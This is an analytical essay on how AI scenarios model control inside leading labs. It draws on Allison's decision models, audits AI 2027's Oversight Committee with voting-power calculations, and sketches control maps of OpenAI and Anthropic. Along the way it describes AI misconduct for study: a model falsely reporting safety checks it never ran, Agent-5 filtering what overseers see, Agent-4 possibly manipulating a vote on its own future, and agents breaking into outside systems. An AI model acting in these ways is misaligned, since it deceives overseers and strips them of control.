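# Who controls the leading AI developer from within: building and judging scenarios that look inside the lab

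## The lab as a single actor, and what that leaves out

A scenario about advanced AI describes one way events could go, worked out step by step from stated assumptions and usually dated by month or year. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios to test their plans against several possible futures, so a scenario can be useful without being likely. Most scenarios centre on a leading developer, or lab, which is the company with the most capable AI systems at that point in the story. Sometimes a government takes over the company and leads in its place. Either way, writers tend to simplify the leader by giving it one set of goals and having it make one decision at a time, much as a person would. An organisation simplified in this way is usually called a unitary actor.

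In a real lab, a chief executive, a board, investors, heads of research, safety staff and security staff all have some say. They want different things, and few know everything the others know. AI systems do a growing share of the work. Labs also differ in internal concentration, meaning how few people or systems inside the lab can settle its most consequential decisions. A scenario that treats the leading lab as a single actor cannot represent that difference, even where the ending depends on it.

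### Why writers settle for one actor

Writers planning several scenarios usually start from axes, which are uncertain features of the future that vary from one story to the next. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has two main axes. The first is pace, meaning whether AI-automated research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is whether a single developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario then splits into two endings.

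The plainest reason to treat the leading lab as a single actor is to limit the number of scenarios. Two axes with two values each make four combinations, and adding three yes-or-no questions about the inside of the company makes thirty-two, which is more than anyone will read. The other reason is that most writers have a race in mind. If the story is about who is ahead and whether the leader can slow down without losing its lead, it is natural to treat each competitor as a single actor, as AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario of 2025, largely does.

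Scenarios tend to stop treating the lab as a single actor when the stakes rise. In CFG's fastest scenario, "FrontierAI" mostly behaves as a unit: it withholds a model, offers the government a compromise, and launches a product. But some of the turning points involve particular people inside the company. A small team suspects that the company's models only appear to follow its rules, and executives dismiss the worry. The chief executive resists the American president's request to release Pantheon, the company's strongest system, until Pantheon itself persuades him. A different chief executive, or a board with a vote on the matter, might have changed the story, but neither of the two main axes varies who makes such decisions inside the company.

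### Allison's three models

Political scientists had the same difficulty with governments in the 1960s. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) asked why the United States chose a blockade and gave three answers, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

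He illustrates the difference with a chess game that an observer follows on a screen, seeing the moves but not who makes them. The observer will assume one player with one plan. After enough games, odd patterns might lead the observer to suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players who share the pieces and bargain over every move.

The rational-actor model treats a government as a single player. On this reading of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States compared six options, from doing nothing to invasion, and chose a blockade because it had the best consequences. A blockade was firm without being a first strike, it left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and it put any clash at sea near Florida, where American forces were strongest. An analyst using this model works backwards from an act to the aim that would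 make it reasonable.

Under the organisational-process model, a government is a collection of large organisations with fixed routines, and its leaders choose among whatever those routines can deliver. The model helps explain when the United States discovered the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 4 October a committee approved a spy flight over western Cuba. The State Department then pressed for something less risky, while the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilots should fly, and the successful flight took place ten days after the approval. Allison also suspects that the Navy never carried out President Kennedy's order to move its blockade line closer to Cuba. He infers this from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded, and admits that the reconstruction is somewhat speculative. The model's rule for prediction, which is often right, is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly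 what it is doing today.

The bargaining model, which Allison calls bureaucratic politics, concerns the people at the top, who have separate jobs, unequal power and different ideas of what the problem is. Kennedy at first wanted an air strike. But three of the men he trusted most, his brother Robert Kennedy, his adviser Theodore Sorensen and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, backed the blockade, and it mattered to him who supported each option. Allison judges that if the same president had faced the same threat eighteen months earlier, when Robert Kennedy and Sorensen had no seat in such meetings, he would most probably have ordered an air strike.

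Suppose that a lab starts using a new AI model two weeks after a worrying test result. A writer using the rational-actor model considers the rival three months behind and what the lab would lose by waiting. This helps because a writer absorbed in office politics easily forgets that any chief executive would face the same pressure. A writer using the organisational model asks about procedure. The safety checklist may cover only public launches, not use inside the company, or the lab may have no way to suspend some AI agents without suspending them all. Allison notes that Tsar Nicholas could order full mobilisation in 1914 or none, because his army had no plan for a partial one, and a lab could have equally few options. A writer using the bargaining model asks who attended the decision meeting, whose standing depended on the launch, and whether the head of safety had influence with the chief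 executive.

Whether a writer treats the lab as a single actor also affects how much intention they read into events. The American fleet stayed in harbour despite several warnings before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. On the single-actor view, only mass incompetence or a conspiracy could explain this. Allison's organisational explanation is that the Navy did on 7 December what it had done the day before. Similarly, a lab that has not acted on an alarming result may be hiding it, or the result may still be waiting for someone to review it.

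Theorists have criticized Allison's models. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found it hard to tell what each one assumes, and judged the rational-actor version much too simple and the bargaining version in some ways too complex. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of his book on the crisis in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that it leaves some of the conceptual problems unresolved. It seems safest to use the models as lists of things to look for rather than as theories that yield predictions.

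Two of Bendor and Hammond's points are more directly useful. First, a writer who replaces one actor with several must state whether they share the same goals, because the answer changes how the scenario unfolds. Second, even people who agree on everything and reason perfectly still have to work out who should tell what to whom. A lab can therefore make a terrible decision even when nobody in it means harm or disagrees with the others.

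### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which a person may hold by law, charter, votes or job title. Effective control is the ability to determine what happens, whoever holds the right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a standard treatment of the distinction in economics, calls effective control over decisions "real authority" and argues that it depends on who has the information.

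Kennedy, for example, had the authority to order an air strike, and he wanted a narrow one on the missile sites alone. The Air Force told him that it could not guarantee more than ninety per cent success, and he gave up the idea. According to Allison, the Air Force had not studied a narrow strike carefully. Its planners had classed the missiles as mobile and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days, and the narrow strike went back on the list of options. Kennedy's formal authority never changed, but during the first week much of the effective control over this choice lay with planners whose estimate nobody had questioned.

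Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that shift real authority towards subordinates. All three are easy to imagine at a lab in a race. They also argue that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Their theory concerns people, but a manager who hands work to an AI system faces a similar trade-off. Formal authority can also fail when someone uses it openly, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and he was back within days.

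### What there is to control in a lab

Discussions of who controls an AI company often refer to weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so control of the weights depends partly on who can copy the file that contains them.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the system is ever released to the public. In CFG's fastest scenario, the lab keeps its newest model for its own research and skips time-consuming safety measures to do so. When it later releases a model to great excitement, few outsiders know that the model is already five months out of date. An outside check that begins at public release would not cover those five months.

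A model specification states how a company's AI should behave and whose instructions come first. Changing it can alter the conduct of every copy of the model at once, which no memo to human staff could do. But the specification does not settle who is in charge. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that the published rules of Anthropic, one of the leading labs, already forbid its models to resist being shut down. The rules do not specify who has the power to shut a model down, or who is accountable for failing to use it.

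### Three questions about the inside

A scenario writer does not need a full organisation chart. Three questions catch most of what the unitary actor leaves out.

**Who can decide?** The answer should cover who has the right and who has the ability to make the important decisions: starting a large training run, using a model inside the company, releasing it, changing its specification, and copying its weights.

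Treating a lab as a single actor assumes that whatever one part of it knows, the whole knows, which is not true of real organisations. In September 1962 a CIA agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on a Cuban road. His report took nine days to reach headquarters. Two days before it arrived, the heads of American intelligence approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put such missiles in Cuba. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a modern case in which the delay was longer. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised communication and internet access by AI agents in the company's training and testing. They understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face.

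**Does a person or an AI system decide?** Job titles are a poor guide to this. In CFG's fastest scenario, people still hold the leading posts by 2030, but their work consists of approving what the AI recommends, because it is nearly always right. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people may also keep formal authority but lose practical control if a system changes faster than they can understand and challenge it.

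An invented company, Alder, shows how much the answers can matter. In March 2029, Alder leads its nearest rival by six months and has just trained a model that can do most of the work of its research engineers. A test reveals that the model sometimes reports finishing safety checks that it never ran.

In one version, internal deployment requires signatures from the chief executive and two directors. The test result reaches the whole board and an outside evaluator within days, and a person approves every large training run. The directors refuse to sign. Fixing the model takes seven weeks, which cuts Alder's lead to a little over four months, and the corrected model starts work in May.

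In the other version, the chief executive alone approves internal deployment, and four people see the test result. AI agents schedule the training runs while a manager reads a weekly summary. The model starts work that afternoon. By June it has trained a successor with the same fault, the manager's summaries draw on the successor's reports, and nobody at Alder can say which of the spring's safety checks took place.

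Both versions have the same leader, lead and date, and an outsider in April would see no difference between them because Alder has released nothing in either. The shared arrangement is not necessarily better. A writer could give the rival a worse fault and make the seven weeks the serious mistake. It also helps to change one answer at a time. If the chief executive alone still approves deployment but the board sees the test result, the directors cannot block the deployment, but they can question it or replace him.

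### When one actor is good enough

Allison thought the unitary actor was a productive shorthand that hides some things, and his account of the blockade suggests when it is adequate. American interests and military strength made some strong reaction likely whoever made the decision, but he needed the other two models to explain why the reaction was this blockade at this time. By the same reasoning, treating a lab as one actor is enough for questions about outside pressure to which any plausible management would respond alike, such as how a chip shortage affects the leading labs or how a rival's breakthrough changes what a lab would lose by pausing. It works badly for questions about whether a warning stops a launch or who commands the systems afterwards.

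The more serious defence of treating the lab as a single actor is that there is little evidence about what happens inside it. Allison had memoirs, congressional hearings and accounts from participants, and he still found that reliable reports of bargaining inside a government are rare. Documents leave the bargaining out, each participant knows only a small part of it, and memories soon become distorted. A writer studying a private company has less evidence, and none about the future. Readers can mistake details about imaginary factions for knowledge. Bendor and Hammond warn of a related danger, that a model with too many parts yields few testable claims. With enough factions, a writer can make a scenario reach any ending.

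This is a good argument for adding only a little detail about the lab's interior, but a weaker one for adding none. Treating the lab as a single actor is also a guess about its interior. It assumes that news reaches whoever decides and that orders turn into action, and the evidence for this is no better than the evidence for a more detailed picture. Bendor and Hammond also point to a simple first step, which is to keep the single actor but drop the assumption that it is fully informed. The writer can then change the answer to one of the three questions, run the story again, and leave out the extra detail if the ending doesn't change.

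## Reading a scenario for its assumptions about internal control

A reader audits a published scenario by going through it in order and noting, at each important decision, who in the story knows enough to decide and whose choice settles the matter. Writers rarely set this out in one place, so the reader has to piece it together from footnotes, job titles and vote counts.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good scenario to practise on because it is unusually specific. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is usually a few months behind. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that may be working against the company. In the Race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually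 wipe out humanity. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to safer models, people stay in charge, and the committee ends up controlling the most powerful systems in the world.

### Who knows about each model

| Model and date in the story | Who knows inside OpenBrain | Who knows outside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, late 2025 | Researchers use it, and the authors mention no secrecy among staff | The public, after its release in early 2026 |
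| Agent-2, January 2027 | 200 people know its full capabilities | 50 American officials, and the Chinese government through its spies |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | Staff working on the models, who soon need security clearances | The president and his advisers by May; close allies, in part, by August; the public gets a smaller version in July |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | The restricted group, in which alignment researchers circulate a warning | The public, through a leak in October |

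According to a footnote, 200 OpenBrain employees know about Agent-2. Of these, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on testing for dangerous abilities, and 10 on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The other 10 are executives. OpenBrain has about 3,000 staff, so roughly one employee in 15 knows about Agent-2, and one in 300 is an alignment researcher who knows about it.

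It helps to check who is missing from such a list. This one has no category for directors. The company's board comes up only once in the scenario, when Kokotajlo and colleagues write that by September 2027 OpenBrain's human staff relate to the AI systems roughly as the board relates to the company. They mean that the staff can barely follow what is going on, but the comparison also amounts to a large assumption about internal control. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, yet this one plays no part in either ending.

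Other assumptions concern whether outsiders learn what happens inside the company. In May OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some people who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. Britain has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external release, so the British government learns nothing about a model used only in-house. In August the American government wiretaps employees. In October somebody still gives the alignment researchers' warning to the *New York Times*.

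That leak matters a great deal to the plot. Until then, only the safety team and company leaders argue about Agent-4, and the leaders are interested but find the evidence circumstantial. Afterwards, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House was already nervous, so it might have tightened its control of the company anyway. But Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down partly to immense public pressure, most of which results from one employee's decision to talk to a newspaper.

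### What the committee votes on

In October 2027, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body made up of company leaders and "several government employees". The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after staff protest.

Researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

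The Race ending begins with the committee voting 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4, and the Slowdown ending begins with it voting 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Kokotajlo and colleagues never state that the committee has ten members at this point, but this follows from the count if nobody was absent or abstained. They also leave out how many of the ten come from the company, who chairs the meetings, how the chief executive votes, and what happens in a tie.

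Some of these gaps would change the story. Suppose that six members come from the company and four from the government. If the 6–4 vote to continue splits along that line, the White House, which has just considered removing the chief executive, would see its own people outvoted on a question of national security and would probably challenge the decision. If the six votes instead come from four executives and two officials, the government has no united position to defend and the decision is much more likely to hold.

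The wording of the motion also matters, because whoever drafts it decides what a tie means. Two members must change their minds to get from one ending to the other. If only one does, the vote is 5–5, and a tied motion normally fails. Agent-4 then stops if the motion was to continue, but keeps running if the motion was to slow down.

### How much one vote is worth

A standard measure of voting power, usually named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, counts how often a voter is decisive, meaning that the result would change if they switched sides. For example, a committee might have ten members who each vote by tossing a coin, with six votes needed to pass a motion.

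For any one member, the other nine can vote in 2⁹ = 512 ways, all equally likely. The member is decisive only when exactly five of the nine are in favour, because their vote is then the sixth needed to pass the motion. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so each member is decisive in 126 of 512 cases, or 24.6 per cent.

Now suppose a leader controls four votes, their own and three others, as a chief executive might if their deputies also have seats. The six remaining members can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the leader is in favour, the motion needs two more votes and gets them in 57 of the 64 cases. If the leader is against, it passes only when all six others support it, which happens in one case. The leader therefore changes the result in 56 of 64 cases, or 87.5 per cent.

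Each of the other six has lost most of their influence, although nobody has lost a seat or a vote. One of them is decisive if the leader's four votes are in favour and exactly one of the other five members agrees, which can happen in five ways, or if the leader is against and all five are in favour, which can happen in one way. That makes 6 cases out of 64, or 9.4 per cent, down from 24.6 per cent.

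The result gives a way to test the Slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the faction that wants to move fast remains strong after the vote. If the chief executive led that faction and commanded four votes, the committee could have voted 6–4 against him only if all six other members opposed him. That could happen under heavy public pressure, but to make the ending believable, a writer would have to explain how all six were persuaded. For the Race ending, only two of them would need to side with him.

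One reader of the scenario argued in an online discussion that if the evidence is so inconclusive that each committee member is more likely than not to reject a slowdown, a larger committee makes a slowdown less likely. When each person has a 40 per cent chance of favouring it, a single decision-maker slows down 40 per cent of the time, while a nine-member committee deciding by majority does so about 27 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 60 per cent, the committee slows down about 73 per cent of the time. Spreading authority more widely is therefore not automatically safer. The same reader also saw a danger that a company controlled by one person might never face an oversight committee.

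These figures all assume members vote independently. But real members talk to each other and read the same briefing papers. If one misleading paper persuades all of them, ten votes are worth little more than one.

The measure also leaves out most of what gives people power on a committee. It does not account for the agenda or for who supplies the information, and it assumes that someone carries out whatever the committee decides. The agenda matters because 24.6 per cent of votes in the coin-toss model are ties, and the wording of the motion settles them.

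That last assumption is doubtful in AI 2027. When the committee votes, Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and handles its cybersecurity. The model specification is vague, but it seems to put company leaders at the top of the chain of command. In the Slowdown ending, the committee changes this only in November, when it ranks its formal orders above those of individual project leaders. So in October the committee has formal authority over Agent-4, but it seems to depend on executives to pass on its orders.

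### What happens to the committee in each ending

The committee stays in place throughout the Race ending but matters less and less, a change the organisation chart would not show. The company makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and by November 2027 Agent-5 controls what the committee sees, passing on reassuring evidence and withholding anything alarming. The committee is delighted with the results and gives Agent-5 more freedom. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the people in charge almost always grant it.

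In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down but does not shut Agent-4 down at once. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of the model use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as many experts as before. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, and only then persuade the leadership to switch the model off. The ending therefore depends on outsiders gaining access as well as on two changed votes. If the committee had left the inquiry to the ten alignment researchers already inside, the case against Agent-4 might have stayed circumstantial.

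The government then merges the leading American labs into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. The committee adopts two rules to restrain its members: the full committee must approve changes to the model specification, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI systems.

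The first rule is ambiguous. If "full" means unanimous, any member can block a change, but if a majority is enough, a leader with a loyal bloc could rewrite the specification almost alone. The second rule is meant to stop members from secretly using AI to plot against each other, and it seems well suited to that. But Congress, the courts and the public cannot read the logs, so the rule does little to prevent the members from acting together against everyone else.

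The president makes some important decisions himself. In February 2028 he consults the committee, then chooses to race China for military and economic dominance rather than seek a deal. The committee has more say over the 2028 election, and gives both major parties the same access to AI advice. Some members do this on principle, and others fear that a colleague would expose them if they did otherwise.

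Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a few people with great power. In an appendix they argue that the arrangement cannot last, because people would eventually understand the committee's power and demand that it be returned to democratic institutions. The members would then have to give it up or use the AI systems to subvert democracy, and the authors find both outcomes plausible. If the committee is divided, neither side can use the AI systems freely and Congress may regain some influence. But ambitious members might remove or buy off those who object, and some might hold on to power because they fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover past crimes. The authors expect the real struggle to have taken place in 2028, out of public view.

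In a footnote, AI 2027 compares both the AI systems in its Race ending and the Oversight Committee in its Slowdown ending to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a group able to shape later generations however it likes.

The authors wrote the Race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend the resulting Slowdown ending, and they attribute it partly to luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The two endings are therefore not simply a bad outcome and a good one separated by a sensible vote. The Slowdown ending is better evidence about what it might take to avoid losing control to AI systems than about whether a committee of this kind is safe.

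### What Agent-4 does not do

In the best-known objection to the Slowdown ending, a reader asked why Agent-4, which runs cybersecurity and has a great deal to lose, would wait quietly in the days before the vote while the committee debated its future. Both factions presumably had access to it. It could have given better advice to the members who wanted to continue, or leaked damaging stories about those who wanted to stop.

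One of the authors replied that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but too weak at office politics to be sure of the result. He added that the Race ending already depicts an AI system winning by persuasion, so the objection may only mean that the Slowdown ending is less likely. He also hoped that the committee would decide out of Agent-4's sight and cut off its shared memory before it could react. The reader was not satisfied, because cutting off the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system responsible for security.

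The author then said that none of this had happened in the wargames his team had run, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best they had received so far. The absence of these moves is weak evidence about what a capable system would do, because a person plays the AI system in a wargame and can make only the moves they think of. The objection seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that the Slowdown ending follows from the vote as written, though a writer could answer it by giving the committee a way to deliberate and act that does not depend on Agent-4.

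AI 2027 also leaves out chance events involving the people in charge. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. Its examples of what real life might add include the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Most of its other examples, such as wars and tariffs, would affect the speed of the race. A scandal about a chief executive could also change who controls the company overnight. On a committee where one person commands four votes, losing that person would matter far more than losing an ordinary member.

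### A team that hides from its own company

*The Last Invention of Man* (2017) is an older story about secrecy inside a company, which the magazine Nautilus published from *Life 3.0*, a book by MIT professor Max Tegmark. The chief executive picks a small group of idealistic researchers, the "Omega Team", and together they deceive the rest of the company. In AI 2027, by contrast, the leadership decides who may know about a model, and officials are on the list.

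On a Friday morning, the Omegas launch Prometheus, an AI system that is very good at programming other AI systems. Their colleagues regard them as likeable dreamers who are decades from success, and their families and friends believe they are on a corporate retreat. Within days Prometheus is earning about a million dollars a day by doing small online tasks under false names, and the team no longer has to ask the chief financial officer for money. Later it earns billions from films and inventions, which it sells through companies whose staff do not know whom they work for, and the Omegas end up running the world.

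The conversation with the finance chief is the main internal check in the story, though it is easy to overlook. A person who approves budgets does not need to understand AI to notice that a research group wants a great deal of computing power. Tegmark removes this check by letting the team start on a cluster it already has and pay for its own growth almost at once. This would be much harder in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its network of data centres by late 2025. A writer who hides a team in a company like that has to explain who pays for its computing power and why nobody asks what it is for.

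Tegmark looks inside the company but treats the team almost as a single actor. The Omegas decide, worry and celebrate together. Only one member visibly stands out, a cybersecurity specialist who talks the others out of selling computer games because Prometheus might use the software to escape. In the several years the Nautilus text covers, nobody resigns, leaks the secret or demands a larger share of the power. The story ends by asking what the team's plan for the world is, and Tegmark doesn't indicate how its members would settle a disagreement about it. AI 2027, by contrast, spends little time on how a small group might keep a secret and much more on how its members might fall out.

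### A checklist for other scenarios

The same audit works on any scenario with a leading developer. Auditing a long one takes an hour or two, and the author will often have left several of these questions unanswered.

- **Knowledge.** For each model, write down who knows what it can do and from what date. Note anyone with a right to know who never appears, such as a director or a regulator.
- **The decision.** At each turning point, write down the exact question, the options on the table and who put them there.
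- **The rule.** Find the number of votes needed and what happens in a tie. If the text only implies the size of the committee, try another size.
- **Blocs.** Mark members who owe their seats or jobs to the same person, count them as one voter, and work out the odds again.
- **Evidence.** Trace what the decision-makers read back to the person or AI system that produced it, and check whether that source gains from the answer.
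- **Obedience.** Ask whose orders the AI systems follow if the committee and the company's managers disagree.
- **Money and computing power.** If a group acts in secret, find out who pays and who would see the bill.
- **The lone insider.** Look for a leak, refusal or resignation on which the plot depends. Take it out and see whether the ending survives.

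## Mapping who can decide inside a real company

A control map is a table of a company's most consequential decisions and the people who can make, stop, bypass or discover each one. Someone inventing a lab can fill in the table freely, but a scenario about a real company, or an invented one modelled on it, should start from how that company works now. OpenAI and Anthropic are good companies to practise on, because both have unusual structures that regulators, journalists and critics have examined in public.

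Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to publish a "governance map" that names who holds each power, who can override them and who must be told about an override. Until labs do, a writer can draw a rough version from filings, company policies and press reports.

### Drawing the map

The first step is to fix a date, because these arrangements change quickly. The next is to list the decisions, and five are enough for most scenarios: the training, internal use, release and specification decisions listed earlier, plus the dismissal of the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which incidents staff class as minor, can make it inevitable. If the plot depends on one of those earlier decisions, the map needs a row for it.

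For each decision, answer four questions:

1. Who may approve it? Name a person or body and, for a body, the number of votes it needs.
2. Who may veto it? Some bodies must sign before anything happens, and others can only object. The difference shows when nobody tells them: without the signature the project waits, but without an objection it goes ahead.
3. Who can act without asking? This is often an engineer or a small team with the right access.
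4. Who would find out, and how soon?

The next step is to note how you know each answer. An answer may rest on a law or contract, a policy the company can rewrite, a past occasion when somebody used the power, or a guess. Rosenbacke and colleagues put great weight on past use, and call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Their example is the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

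The last step is to trace each name to whoever can remove that person. A head of safety with a veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace them immediately.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, and no investor had a vote. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without having to warn anyone, and nobody could veto the decision.

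On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. According to press reports at the time, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them.

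An independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that the precise dynamics are still disputed. People often retell the episode as a fight between safety and profit, but a writer who borrows it for a scenario should not assume that the directors had seen a dangerous model.

The board had the authority it claimed, and a reader using a map with only four columns would have predicted that its decision would stand. The map therefore needs another column for whose cooperation the decision requires afterwards. In this case, the directors needed the staff to keep working and the investors to keep funding the company, though neither group had any formal say.

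### OpenAI since its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can still appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

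The same memorandum strengthened the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, describes a four-member committee, which Altman had left the year before.

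A control map for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 might look like this. Asterisks mark guesses.

| Decision | Who may approve | Who may veto | Who can act without asking | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Senior management* | The safety committee, if the run counts as a safety matter | Research teams, for smaller runs* | Staff on the project* |
| Use a new model internally | Management, under its own safety policy | The safety committee, on the same condition | Teams that test models | Possibly nobody for weeks |
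| Release a model | Altman or someone he designates | The safety committee | Nobody, short of a leak* | Everyone |
| Change the model specification | Senior management* | The safety committee, on the same condition | Staff who run the training* | Users, if behaviour changes noticeably* |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing directors first | A majority of the board | Everyone, within hours |

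The condition in the veto column comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. It describes the committee as having an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security, but points out that OpenAI has never publicly defined those actions. The committee is one of the most powerful bodies in the industry if training runs count, but it has no say over internal use if only releases do.

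The release row combines two documents. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. On paper, the committee could overrule Altman by stopping a release, but the framework doesn't cover that power because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring.

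There is some evidence that it can. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a model. He later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had slowed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is stronger evidence than any description of the committee's powers, but it is hard to tell how much the company gave up without knowing which models were delayed or for how long.

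GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities critical, the top level in its framework. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced the start of a limited release. The committee must therefore have either approved Astra or raised no objection, and outsiders can't tell which. A scenario has to specify which happened, because a committee that examined and approved the model will behave differently next time from one that merely didn't object.

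#### Who finds out about internal use

The row for internal use is the weakest, as the Hugging Face incident showed. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The monitoring system that reads models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

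Somebody decided to carry on at each of those dates, and the critics could not establish whether the safety committee knew about any of it. A veto over internal use is ineffective if the people who hold it learn about a problem from the news.

The law offers less support here too. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but Not For Private Gain argues that a second, narrower policy, published in May 2026, mostly covers external deployment. Breaking the second policy, rather than the framework, exposes the company to penalties under California's AI safety law.

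#### How independent the committee is

Tracing who can remove the company's directors leads to the Foundation, which can replace them. But for most of the year after the restructuring, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so the Foundation's veto in the last row of the map would have meant directors overruling themselves. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

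OpenAI had promised a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit board, and the appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, appears to fulfil that promise. He also joined the safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published six days after the Astra announcement, he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

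His arrival changes the map a little because the committee now has a member who understands the technical evidence and has publicly committed to taking it seriously. But he has only one vote, and he depends on the company to show him what is happening.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of share and sells only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two single shares from the other classes carry most of the control.

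Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of some directors, through a company called Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the seven decide by majority how to cast these votes, so any four of them control the whole block. Each founder also has another 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they control about 61 per cent of the votes. If they split four to three, the larger group still controls more than 56 per cent and the smaller one less than 5.

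The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the second share. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had been appointed a trustee. The trust's share has no economic value and no vote on most matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

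#### The seventh seat

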